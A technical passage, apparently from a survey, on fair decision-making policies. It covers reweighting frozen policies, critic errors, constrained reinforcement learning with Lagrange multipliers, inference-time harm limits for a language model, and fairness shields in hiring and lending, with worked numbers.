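FairDICE, the method by Kim and colleagues (2025) that learns from a fixed dataset, also accounts for later changes. It optimises how often each state-action pair occurs, rather than the action probabilities. Expected returns are linear in these frequencies, so maximising a concave welfare function of the returns is a convex problem, in which any local optimum is also a global one.

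The solution multiplies each frequency in the dataset by a factor that depends on

e(s, a) = Σ μᵢ rᵢ(s, a) + γ E[ν(s')] − ν(s).

Here μᵢ is a learned weight for user i, and ν(s) is a learned value that acts as the soft value. If the penalty for deviating from the data is a KL divergence with coefficient 1/λ, the factor is proportional to exp(λe), so the new policy is an exponential reweighting of the policy that produced the data. An operator with recordings from the frozen agent could in principle use e as the score.

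The weight μᵢ is the rate at which welfare rises with user i's expected return. For log welfare, this is one divided by the return. On the van's best day for log welfare, (15, 10), Ana's weight is 1/15 and Ben's is 1/10. An hour with Ana then adds 3/15 to the weighted sum and an hour with Ben adds 2/10, which is the same amount, so an agent that maximised only this sum would be indifferent between all possible days, including (30, 0). Kim and colleagues prove that the penalty removes this ambiguity, so that the right fixed weights lead to the same policy as the full welfare problem.

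FairDICE avoids the error of one-round scores, but it covers only some welfare functions. It needs a separate strictly concave function for each user. Log welfare and α-fairness with α above 0 meet this requirement, but GGF does not. FairDICE also maximises the welfare of expected returns, so it doesn't guarantee fair outcomes in individual episodes.

### What the base policy rules out

The base policy limits what reweighting can achieve, even with better scores. An action with probability zero stays at zero however large λ is. For an action with probability 0.0001 to become as likely as one with probability near 1, λ times the difference in their scores has to reach log(10,000), or about 9.2. With two actions and standardised scores, the difference is always 2, so λ must be about 4.6. If a fair outcome takes five such unlikely actions in a row, the soft-value formula requires λ times the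 total gain in welfare to be about 46.

Robotics offers some evidence of how much this matters. *Proxy Policy Steering* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of adapting a large frozen robot policy to new tasks. One existing method changes only the random noise from which the policy generates its actions. It helped the robot wipe up with a tissue, which it sometimes managed already, but not brew coffee, which it had never managed.

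The paper's own method trains two small networks. A reference network imitates the frozen policy on the new task, and a task network starts as a copy of the reference network, then learns from 50 demonstrations. The steered policy multiplies the frozen policy's probability by the ratio of the task network's probability to the reference network's. Over 12 tasks, this raised the average success rate by 55 percentage points, and the robot succeeded at four real-world tasks that it had never completed.

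This is still a multiplication, but the score is the logarithm of the ratio, which can become very large for an action that the reference network almost never takes. The demonstrations provide what the base policy lacks, and for the van they could be the records of a human dispatcher who shared the hours fairly. The real-world success rates come from only ten attempts per task and method, but gains from zero are hard to attribute to chance.

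### Frozen robot controllers

Hossain and colleagues tested frozen agents that had learned by imitating recorded behaviour. Second policies, trained on the same recordings, steered these agents towards new goals, which were speed, efficiency or a balance of the two.

Their multiplicative rule, a product of experts, raises π0 to the power α and the second policy to the power 1 − α. When λ = (1 − α)/α, its most probable action is the same as that of a KL-regularised update, which reweights π0 exponentially by the logarithm of the second policy. For the bell-shaped distributions that control robots, both rules give the same centre. The robots always took the central action, and at α = 0.5 the two rules produced identical returns in all 12 combinations of dataset and goal.

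When the agent samples from a list of actions, the two rules give different probabilities. If π0 gives Ana 0.9 and Ben 0.1, and the second policy gives them 0.2 and 0.8, Ben's probability is 0.40 under the product at α = 0.5 and 0.31 under the KL-regularised update at λ = 1. Ana is still the more likely choice under both rules.

Steering usually made the robots worse at the new goals. At α = 0.5, the steered agents did better than the frozen ones in 2 of the 12 combinations and worse in 10, and their average return was 1,036, compared with 1,507 for the frozen agents. When the best rule and strength were chosen afterwards for each combination, steering helped in four, made no clear difference in five and hurt in three, all of which had speed as the goal.

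Besides the random and noisy second policies, Hossain and colleagues tested an undertrained one, which reduced the average return from 1,410.5 to 1,110 under the multiplicative rule and to 753 under the additive one. Of the three, only the random policy did no harm under the multiplicative rule, so a fairness critic that makes confident errors is probably more dangerous than one that barely distinguishes between actions.

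The effect of steering also depended on the quality of the frozen agent. Among agents trained on mediocre recordings, seven of nine combinations showed no clear change at α = 0.9. Among agents trained on recordings that included expert runs, steering hurt in eight of nine combinations at four of the strengths and in all nine at α = 0.9. According to the abstract, it hurt in all nine at every strength, but the paper's table contradicts this. Hossain and colleagues call this a competence ceiling, because an agent near the best possible return has little room to improve.

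A ceiling explains why the return doesn't rise, but not why it collapses. One running robot's return fell from 4,796 to −534 at α = 0.9, which means it ran backwards. An exponent of 0.9 does not give the frozen agent 90% of the influence, because the second distribution has more influence when it is narrow. The tables for these harder tests also report the original reward, so part of the loss under the efficiency goal may be an intended trade-off.

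Reweighting is also limited by what the frozen agent can already do. In two maze tasks, the frozen agent never reached the goal, and neither did any steered version. Reweighting by a fairness score likewise can't distribute rewards that the agent can't earn.

### Errors in the critic

The lemma also limits the loss that wrong scores can cause. Suppose every score is within δ of the true action value. Errors can reduce welfare only where reweighting changes probabilities, so the average advantage of π' in any state is at least −2δ times the share of probability moved in that state. Over T steps, expected welfare can fall by at most 2δT, however strong the reweighting is. If the van's scores are within 0.1 of the truth, expected GGF can fall by at most 2 points over a day, or at most 1 if reweighting moves no more than half of the probability in each hour.

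Errors in the critic's scores are the best argument for a moderate λ, since a lower λ moves less probability. An error in the difference between two actions' scores multiplies the odds between them by exp(λ × error). At λ = 10, an error of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 2.7, and an error of 0.5 multiplies them by 148. As λ grows, the agent increasingly picks whichever action the critic overrates most.

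The limit on the error has to hold in every state that π' visits, including states that are rare in the recordings. Hossain and colleagues show how badly this can fail. They trained a critic for the new goals, with a remaining error of 2.6% to 4.0% on the recorded data, and then shifted the frozen agent's actions in the direction the critic rated higher. At λ = 1, the average return was 438, compared with 1,507 for the frozen agent. The weakest of the three strengths they tried, λ = 1/3, was best every time, but even then the agent lost more than 100 points in 7 of 12 combinations.

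Keeping the base policy in the formula prevents some of these errors. In a separate offline test, when a critic alone chose the actions, 99.9% of its choices had a probability below 0.001 under the frozen base policy. When Hossain and colleagues multiplied a policy derived from the critic by the base policy, that share fell to 4.8%, compared with 0.2% for the base policy alone.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which trains a critic to give low values to actions missing from the data, improved the result further. Steering with this critic earned an average of 1,356, still below the frozen agent. The actions that help a neglected person are often ones that the base policy rarely takes, so a welfare critic trained this way would underrate the actions that the operator wants to make more likely.

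## Meeting a fixed fairness threshold: constrained reinforcement learning and shields

Critic errors are a reason to keep the strength λ moderate, but an operator can't choose λ by caution alone when a contract guarantees at least 8 jobs a day or the law caps the gap between two groups. The operator then has to find an adjustment that meets the requirement.

### The price of a limit

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a sequential decision problem in which the agent maximises its expected reward J while keeping at least one other expected total F (such as Ben's jobs) at or above a threshold c. A rule that nobody may average less than c needs one constraint per user. A threshold on the GGF of expected returns also fits this form, because the GGF is the lowest of several weighted sums, each of which must reach c.

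The standard method replaces the limit with a price, μ, which is never negative. This gives the Lagrangian:

L(π, μ) = J(π) + μ [F(π) − c].

L subtracts μ from the agent's reward for every unit by which it misses the threshold and adds μ for every unit above it. For any μ, the highest possible L is at least as high as the best reward achievable while meeting the threshold, since a policy that meets the threshold has nothing subtracted. The duality gap is the smallest difference between the two over all values of μ.

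Suppose one action gives user A 1 and user B nothing, the other gives B 0.8 and A nothing, and B must average at least 0.4. If the agent takes the second action with probability p, the total is 1 − 0.2p and B averages 0.8p. The best policy has p = 0.5 and a total of 0.9. The Lagrangian is

L = 1 − 0.2p + μ(0.8p − 0.4).

At μ = 0.25 the terms in p cancel, and L is 0.9 for every p. For any other μ, some p gives a higher L, so the duality gap is zero. The value 0.25 is also the rate at which the total falls as B's minimum rises, so raising the minimum by 0.1 lowers the total by 0.025.

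An agent that always takes the same action can't reach 0.9, because the first action breaks the limit and the second gives a total of only 0.8. Randomising between them reaches 0.9 because the expected outcome can be any weighted average of the two. The same holds over many steps, since randomising between two policies averages their expected totals.

A zero duality gap concerns the value of the best policy, but the Lagrange multiplier alone doesn't identify that policy. The agent never serves B when the multiplier is below 0.25 and always does when it is above. The same switch occurred in the van example when the operator counted each of Ben's jobs 1.5 times, where the multiplier is the 0.5 added to each job's original weight of 1. A training method that alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the multiplier can therefore swing between never serving B and always serving B.

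### From a threshold to a strength

Staying close to a frozen policy removes the switch, because the KL divergence makes the probabilities change gradually. Suppose π0 takes the first action with probability 0.9 and the second with 0.1, and the operator wants the smallest KL divergence that gives B an average of 0.4. The solution is exponential reweighting with B's reward as the score, and the strength λ is the multiplier on the limit. The two actions become equally likely when

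0.1 × exp(0.8λ) = 0.9, so λ = log 9 / 0.8, or about 2.75.

| Threshold for B | Probability of second action | λ | KL from base | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.37 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 2.75 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 4.12 | 1.19 | 0.85 |
| 0.79 | 0.99 | 8.21 | 2.21 | 0.80 |

λ is the rate at which the KL divergence increases as the threshold rises. At a threshold of 0.40, each further 0.01 for B adds about 0.027 to the divergence. λ grows without limit as the threshold approaches 0.8, and no value of λ meets a threshold above that.

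For a single decision, the expected score never falls as λ rises, because its rate of change is the variance of the score. The operator can therefore find λ by binary search, testing the middle value of a range, keeping the half that contains the answer, and repeating.

### Calibrating a frozen language model

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, apply this idea to language models. Their method, LARA, uses one learned score for how helpful a response is, r, and another for how harmful it is, h. It maximises average helpfulness minus a KL penalty, subject to a limit on average harm. With x for the prompt and y for the whole response, the solution is

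π'(y | x) = π0(y | x) exp( λ [ r(x, y) − μ h(x, y) ] ) / Z(x).

The operator fixes λ, and LARA finds μ, the penalty weight on harm. Average harm never rises as μ rises, so binary search works here too. For calibration, Chittepu and colleagues drew 20 responses from the frozen model for each of 2,000 prompts. They could test every candidate value of μ by reweighting these responses, without generating new text.

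To guard against unrepresentative prompts, they repeated the search on 10,000 random resamples of the calibration data, which took about two minutes, and used the price at the 97.5th percentile. The system then generated 20 responses to each new prompt and returned the one with the highest r − μh. With Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about three billion parameters, different limits gave these results (lower harm scores are better):

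| Limit on average harm | Price μ | Average harm reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | no solution | |

The system met every feasible limit, usually with about 0.13 to spare, probably because the penalty weight was chosen cautiously. A small tightening of the limit raised that weight from 1.66 to 17.37. A jump this large means that reweighting the frozen model can achieve little more, and the operator needs a different base policy.

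Chittepu and colleagues also compared LARA with methods that retrain the model. They used 1,024 test prompts and scored the responses with separate reward and cost models. Safe-RLHF, which imposes the same kind of limit during training, had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. LARA with 20 responses did better than the other methods that leave the model frozen. It was also more helpful than SafeDPO, a retraining method that needs less computation than Safe-RLHF, and about as harmless.

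When GPT-4o-mini rated the responses instead, changing the penalty weight made almost no difference. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. But the penalty weight may also change the learned scores more than it changes anything a reader would notice. A fairness threshold in jobs or loans is easier to check, because the operator can count the jobs or loans.

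LARA's theory covers whole responses. An agent that acts step by step is more like a decoder that adjusts its output word by word, and for such decoders Chittepu and colleagues call their constraint weight a heuristic. In their tests on Llama, with the separate models as judges, all the step-by-step methods were less helpful than the unsteered model but also less harmful. Controlled decoding was the best of these methods.

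### When a stronger adjustment misses the threshold

When the task has several steps, binary search can also fail because the scores assume that the base policy makes the later decisions. In the earlier example of an agent that can settle or continue, reweighting with the base policy's values raises expected welfare from 0.30 to 0.56 at λ = 4, but only to 0.51 at λ = 10. An operator with a threshold of 0.55 who tests λ = 10 first would wrongly conclude that the threshold is out of reach.

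Soft values avoid this problem because they account for the later reweighting. When they are exact, expected welfare never falls as λ rises. With an ordinary critic, the operator should run the shaped policy at several strengths and choose the lowest strength at which the policy meets the threshold with a margin larger than the sampling error.

### Group limits during training

An operator who can retrain the policy can build the limit into the training objective. Wen, Bastani and Topcu do this for demographic parity in *Fairness with Dynamics* (2019). They separate the decision-maker's reward, such as a bank's profit, from the individual's benefit, such as getting a loan, and require the average benefit over time to be equal in both groups.

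Their exact method doesn't search over policies directly. It looks for x(s, a), the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. Both the reward and each group's average benefit are linear in these shares, so the problem becomes a linear program:

- maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)
- subject to Σ_a x(s', a) = (1 − γ) D(s') + γ Σ x(s, a) P(s' | s, a) for every state s'
- and the same average benefit in both groups.

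Here D is the distribution of starting states and P gives the probability of the next state. The second line requires the time spent in a state to match the rate at which the agent arrives there. Dividing x(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability of action a in that state. The method finds the best fair policy in polynomial time if there are finitely many states and actions, the transition probabilities are known and nobody changes group.

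Wen and colleagues prove that the best fair policy may have to randomise. The linear program also shows that, with one limit, there is always a best policy that randomises in at most one state. If the van had to do an average of 7 jobs a day for Ben, it could give him three fixed hours and a fourth hour decided by a coin toss. Exponential reweighting would spread the randomness over all ten hours.

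A fair policy may also not exist, for example when no decision can benefit one of the groups. But a fair policy always exists if the benefit depends only on the action, as with a loan offer, because the bank can offer everybody a loan with the same probability.

For larger problems, Wen and colleagues sample many policies and favour those closest to meeting the limit until enough of them meet it, then pick the most profitable. This search can get stuck at a policy that is only locally best. They tested it on a simulated bank based on US credit scores, where being refused a loan makes an applicant less likely to repay later ones. The limit allowed a gap of up to 0.10 between the groups' loan rates.

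| Policy | Bank's reward | Gap in loan rates |
|---|---|---|
| No limit, ignores race | 10.43 | 0.42 |
| Limit that ignores later effects | 10.41 | 0.14 |
| Limit that includes later effects | 10.40 | 0.10 |
| Same loan probability for everybody | 10.00 | 0 |

Reducing the gap from 0.42 to 0.10 lowered the bank's reward by only 0.3%. A limit that ignored later effects had already removed 28 of those 32 percentage points, although Wen and colleagues stress the importance of these effects. They set the size of the effects by hand, so this share might differ for a real bank.

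If the transition probabilities are unknown, Wen and colleagues begin with the policy in the last row, which is fair whatever the probabilities are. They use it to collect data and then switch to the best policy for the estimated probabilities. Given enough data, both phases stay within the limit with high probability. In every version, the limit applies to averages over the population, and a particular year could still be very unequal.

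### An average of eight jobs

Reweighting can meet the contract with Ben on average, but he then gets fewer than 8 jobs on 38% of days. A shield could instead count the hours Ben is still owed and override the agent once that number equals the hours left in the day.

| Rule | Ben's average jobs | Total jobs | Days with fewer than 8 for Ben | Overridden hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 2 | 29 | 99% | 0 |
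| Reweighted to 0.4 | 8 | 26 | 38% | 0 |
| Base policy with shield | 8.0 | 26.0 | 0% | 3.0 |
| Reweighted, with shield | 9.2 | 25.4 | 0% | 0.6 |

The shield alone achieves the same total as reweighting and also meets the contract every day, because it keeps a count of hours while the reweighted policy has no memory. Combining the two requires far fewer overrides than the shield alone but gives Ben more than the contract requires. If Ben cares only about his average, the daily guarantee has no value, and reweighting achieves that average without a long run of overrides at the end of the day.

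### How a fairness shield chooses

The van's shield needs no planning, because there is no downside to waiting until the last possible moment. Hiring is harder because nobody knows who will apply next. The shields by Cano and colleagues minimise the expected penalty for overrides by working backwards from the last decision.

Let v be the lowest expected cost still to come. When all the decisions are in, v is 0 if the bias is within the limit and infinite if it isn't. Before that,

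v(now) = Σ P(candidate) × min{ v(after following the recommendation), cost + v(after overriding it) },

where the sum runs over the possible next candidates. An infinite value marks a path from which the shield might be unable to recover, so it never enters one.

Suppose three candidates apply in turn for a bilingual team, each equally likely to speak language A or language B. At the end, the numbers of A-speakers and B-speakers hired may differ by at most one. The screening program recommends every A-speaker and no B-speaker, and each override costs 1. Without a shield, the team breaks the limit half of the time. The values of v are:

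| A-speakers' lead among those hired | Two candidates left | One candidate left | None left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | cannot occur | infinite | infinite |

With a lead of 1 and one candidate left, the shield can accept the refusal at a cost of 0 if a B-speaker comes, but has to override at a cost of 1 if an A-speaker comes, so the average cost is 0.5. With a lead of 2, another A-speaker would make the limit impossible to meet, so the value is infinite.

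If the first candidate speaks A, hiring has an expected cost of 1 and overriding has an expected cost of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so the shield accepts the recommendation to hire. If the candidate were borderline and the override cost only 0.5, refusing would have the lower expected cost, 0.75. When every override costs 1, the shield lets the program hire the first A-speaker and refuses every later one, which takes 0.625 overrides on average. The team meets the limit by having at most one member, since the shield never hires a B-speaker. Correcting the program's bias against B-speakers costs more than turning away A-speakers.

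The final bias depends only on a few counts, so the computation doesn't need to list every possible history. For demographic parity, these counts are the number of people seen and the number accepted in each group, and all histories with the same four counts can share one value. This makes the computation time polynomial in the number of candidates, while listing every history would take exponential time. With two groups, two recommendations and two final decisions, 100 candidates have 8^100 possible histories, but the computation for demographic parity took about one second and 30 megabytes. Equal opportunity needs extra counters for who turns out to be qualified, and 75 candidates took 1.5 seconds and 1.3 gigabytes.

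### What the guarantee costs

Cano and colleagues tested these shields on four standard datasets about income, reoffending, credit and bank marketing, with five ways of training the underlying classifier and limits of 0.05 to 0.2 on the gap. No run with a shield exceeded the limit, whereas 42% of runs without one exceeded it for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity.

They describe the loss of accuracy as small in most cases, which is true for demographic parity but not for equal opportunity. The table shows the relative loss for an ordinary classifier at a limit of 0.1. The last column shows the loss from answering no to everybody, calculated from the classifiers' accuracy and the share of people whose correct answer is no.

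| Dataset and groups | Loss, demographic parity | Loss, equal opportunity | Loss from always answering no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income, gender | 1.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| Bank marketing, age | 8.7% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| COMPAS reoffending, race | 1.0% | 18.9% | 15.9% |
| German Credit, gender | 0.5% | 54.4% | 60.3% |

The last two columns are so similar that the equal opportunity shields were probably rejecting almost everyone. Accepting no qualified person from either group gives a gap of zero, and at least a quarter of the shielded equal opportunity runs ended with a gap of about zero. When a shield has to allow for every possible sequence of qualified applicants, rejecting almost everyone may be the only safe option, which preserves the guarantee but makes the classifier useless.

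Part of the loss may come from Cano and colleagues computing the shields as if "yes" and "no" recommendations were equally likely and every override carried the same penalty. In the bank data, only 11% of correct answers are "yes", and one of the two age groups makes up 2.6% of the records. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis that develops the same shields, suggests using the classifier's confidence as the penalty, so that the shield changes borderline decisions first. For a frozen policy, the log ratio of the two action probabilities would serve the same purpose.

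### Four types of shield

The shields described so far guarantee fairness at the end of one fixed period. Cano and colleagues call this type FinHzn, for finite horizon. A regulator who checks every quarter may also look at the whole record to date, and decisions that are fair within each quarter can still be unfair over the whole year.

Suppose 49 people from group B and one from group A apply in the first quarter, and the bank refuses them all. In the second quarter, 49 from group A and one from group B apply, and the bank accepts them all. Each quarter has a gap of zero, but over both quarters the bank has accepted 98% of group A and 2% of group B.

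Static-Fair shields do not address this problem and reuse the same FinHzn shield in every period. They guarantee fairness over the whole record only if each period has equal numbers from both groups. Static-BW shields keep each group's acceptance rate inside a fixed band, such as 40% to 50%, in every period, so the group's rate over several periods stays inside it too. A band of that width requires at least ten people from each group in every period. Dynamic shields are recomputed at the start of each period from the full record so far. They require only that the two groups' totals are large enough for the last few decisions not to upset the balance.

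Cano and colleagues ran the three periodic types for ten periods of 50 people. The accuracy losses in the table are for demographic parity at a limit of 0.1.

| Shield | Condition held, parity | Limit met, parity | Limit met, equal opportunity | Accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static-Fair | 0% | 95.7% | 100% | 2.0–8.5% |
| Static-BW | 43.8% | 83.1% | 56.4% | 6.0–11.9% |
| Dynamic | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.5–2.1% |

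Static-Fair did well even though its condition never held, so the condition is stricter than necessary for most real records. Static-BW was less reliable and less accurate. Cano Córdoba explains that once the condition for a Static-BW or Dynamic shield can no longer be met, the shield stops intervening until the next period. Dynamic shields lost most of their accuracy in the early periods, when each decision still changes the average a lot. Their drawback is the extra computation, which is more practical for a bank than for an advertising platform that has to respond immediately.

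All four types assume that the mix of applicants stays the same. If refusals make people less creditworthy, a balanced record can hide the kind of delayed harm that Liu and colleagues found.

### Overriding at random

These shields intervene only when the record is unsafe, and then they take full control. The energy shield by Cano and colleagues intervenes more gradually, using an energy function, ζ, to set the probability of an override. The function is zero at a chosen share, called the pivot, and rises on both sides. When a decision would move the share further from the pivot, the shield flips the decision with probability ζ(m), where m is the share so far.

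Suppose two advertisers should each get half of the placements, but the platform picks the first with probability p = 0.65. While the first advertiser's share is above the pivot, the shield reduces that advertiser's chance of getting the next placement to p(1 − ζ(m)). The resulting policy is a weighted average of the base policy and one that always picks the second advertiser, with weight ζ(m) on the latter. The shield can therefore raise the probability of an action that the base policy never takes, which exponential reweighting can't do.

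In the long run, the share settles where it equals the adjusted probability. For the share to settle at 0.5, the energy there must satisfy 0.65 × (1 − ζ(0.5)) = 0.5, so ζ(0.5) is about 0.23. The pivot must be below 0.5, because the shield doesn't intervene at the pivot and the platform's decisions would push the share back up. Cano and colleagues prove that the share converges to the target with probability 1 and that the shield flips 15% of decisions on average. Any shield must flip at least that many to lower the long-run share from 0.65 to 0.5.

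Cano and colleagues' bound for shorter periods is much weaker. If the share should stay within 0.1 of the target, the probability that it is outside this range after t placements is at most 2 exp(−t/3200). The bound is above 1 until about 2,200 placements and falls below 5% only after about 11,800. They therefore compute the probabilities for the early period exactly and use the bound only for the rest.

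If p is unknown but fixed, the shield can estimate it from past decisions and still converge. If p keeps changing, for example because the platform retrains its model, the theory guarantees only that the share eventually stays within a range. A steeper energy function makes this range narrower.

A version for two groups controls the gap between their acceptance rates. Cano and colleagues compared it with the earlier shields in 18 combinations of dataset, group and training method, with 500 people in each run.

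| Shield | Average gap after a third of the run | Average gap at the end | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.043 | 0.026 | 24.7 |
| Static-Fair | 0.045 | 0.036 | 23.5 |
| Dynamic | 0.072 | 0.072 | 5.9 |

The energy shield ended with the smallest gap, but it also had a stricter long-run target of at most 0.075, while the other two only had to stay within 0.15. The Dynamic shield met that 0.15 limit with a quarter of the interventions. It is the better choice for an operator who needs to meet a fixed limit with as few interventions as possible, while the energy shield is better for one who wants the gap to keep shrinking.

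### Who bears the correction

Fairness shields require each person's group at decision time. In the bilingual team, the shield rejects the second A-speaker for speaking A, regardless of qualifications. This may be acceptable for a language that the job requires. With race or gender, it means treating two otherwise identical people differently because of their group, which may be unlawful even if it produces a balanced record. Training under a group limit and reweighting by a group-based score face the same objection if the policy uses group membership. But in the simulation by Wen and colleagues, the policy that ignored race had the largest gap.

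Cano and colleagues suggest that where a human expert makes the final decision, the shield could correct the program's recommendations before the expert sees them. The shield then no longer guarantees the result, because the expert can overrule it. Unless the system marks the changes, the expert can't tell a recommendation based on merit from one the shield changed to restore a balance.

A second objection is that people's chances depend on the order in which they arrive. In the hiring example, an A-speaker who applies first is certain to get the job, but one who applies second has a chance of 0.5, and one who applies third has a chance of 0.25. The later candidates lose out because of a bias they didn't cause, while the earlier ones keep their advantage. Similarly, most days under the shield end with the van serving Ben for several hours in a row, however urgently Ana needs a repair.

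The burden can also fall on people who arrive early. Suppose three people apply, the acceptance rates of groups A and B may differ by at most 0.4, and the first two applicants both belong to group A. If the shield accepted one and refused the other, group A's rate would be 0.5, and a third applicant from group B would create a gap of 0.5 whether accepted or refused. So the shield has to give the second applicant the same answer as the first, in case the third is from group B. Cano and colleagues note that such lopsided arrivals are rare in most applications.

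Energy shields spread the correction more evenly, because the chance of an override depends on past decisions rather than on how close the deadline is. But no method can guarantee a balanced result in every run without making some decisions depend on earlier ones. Reweighting with fixed probabilities treats early and late applicants alike, so it can guarantee a threshold only on average.
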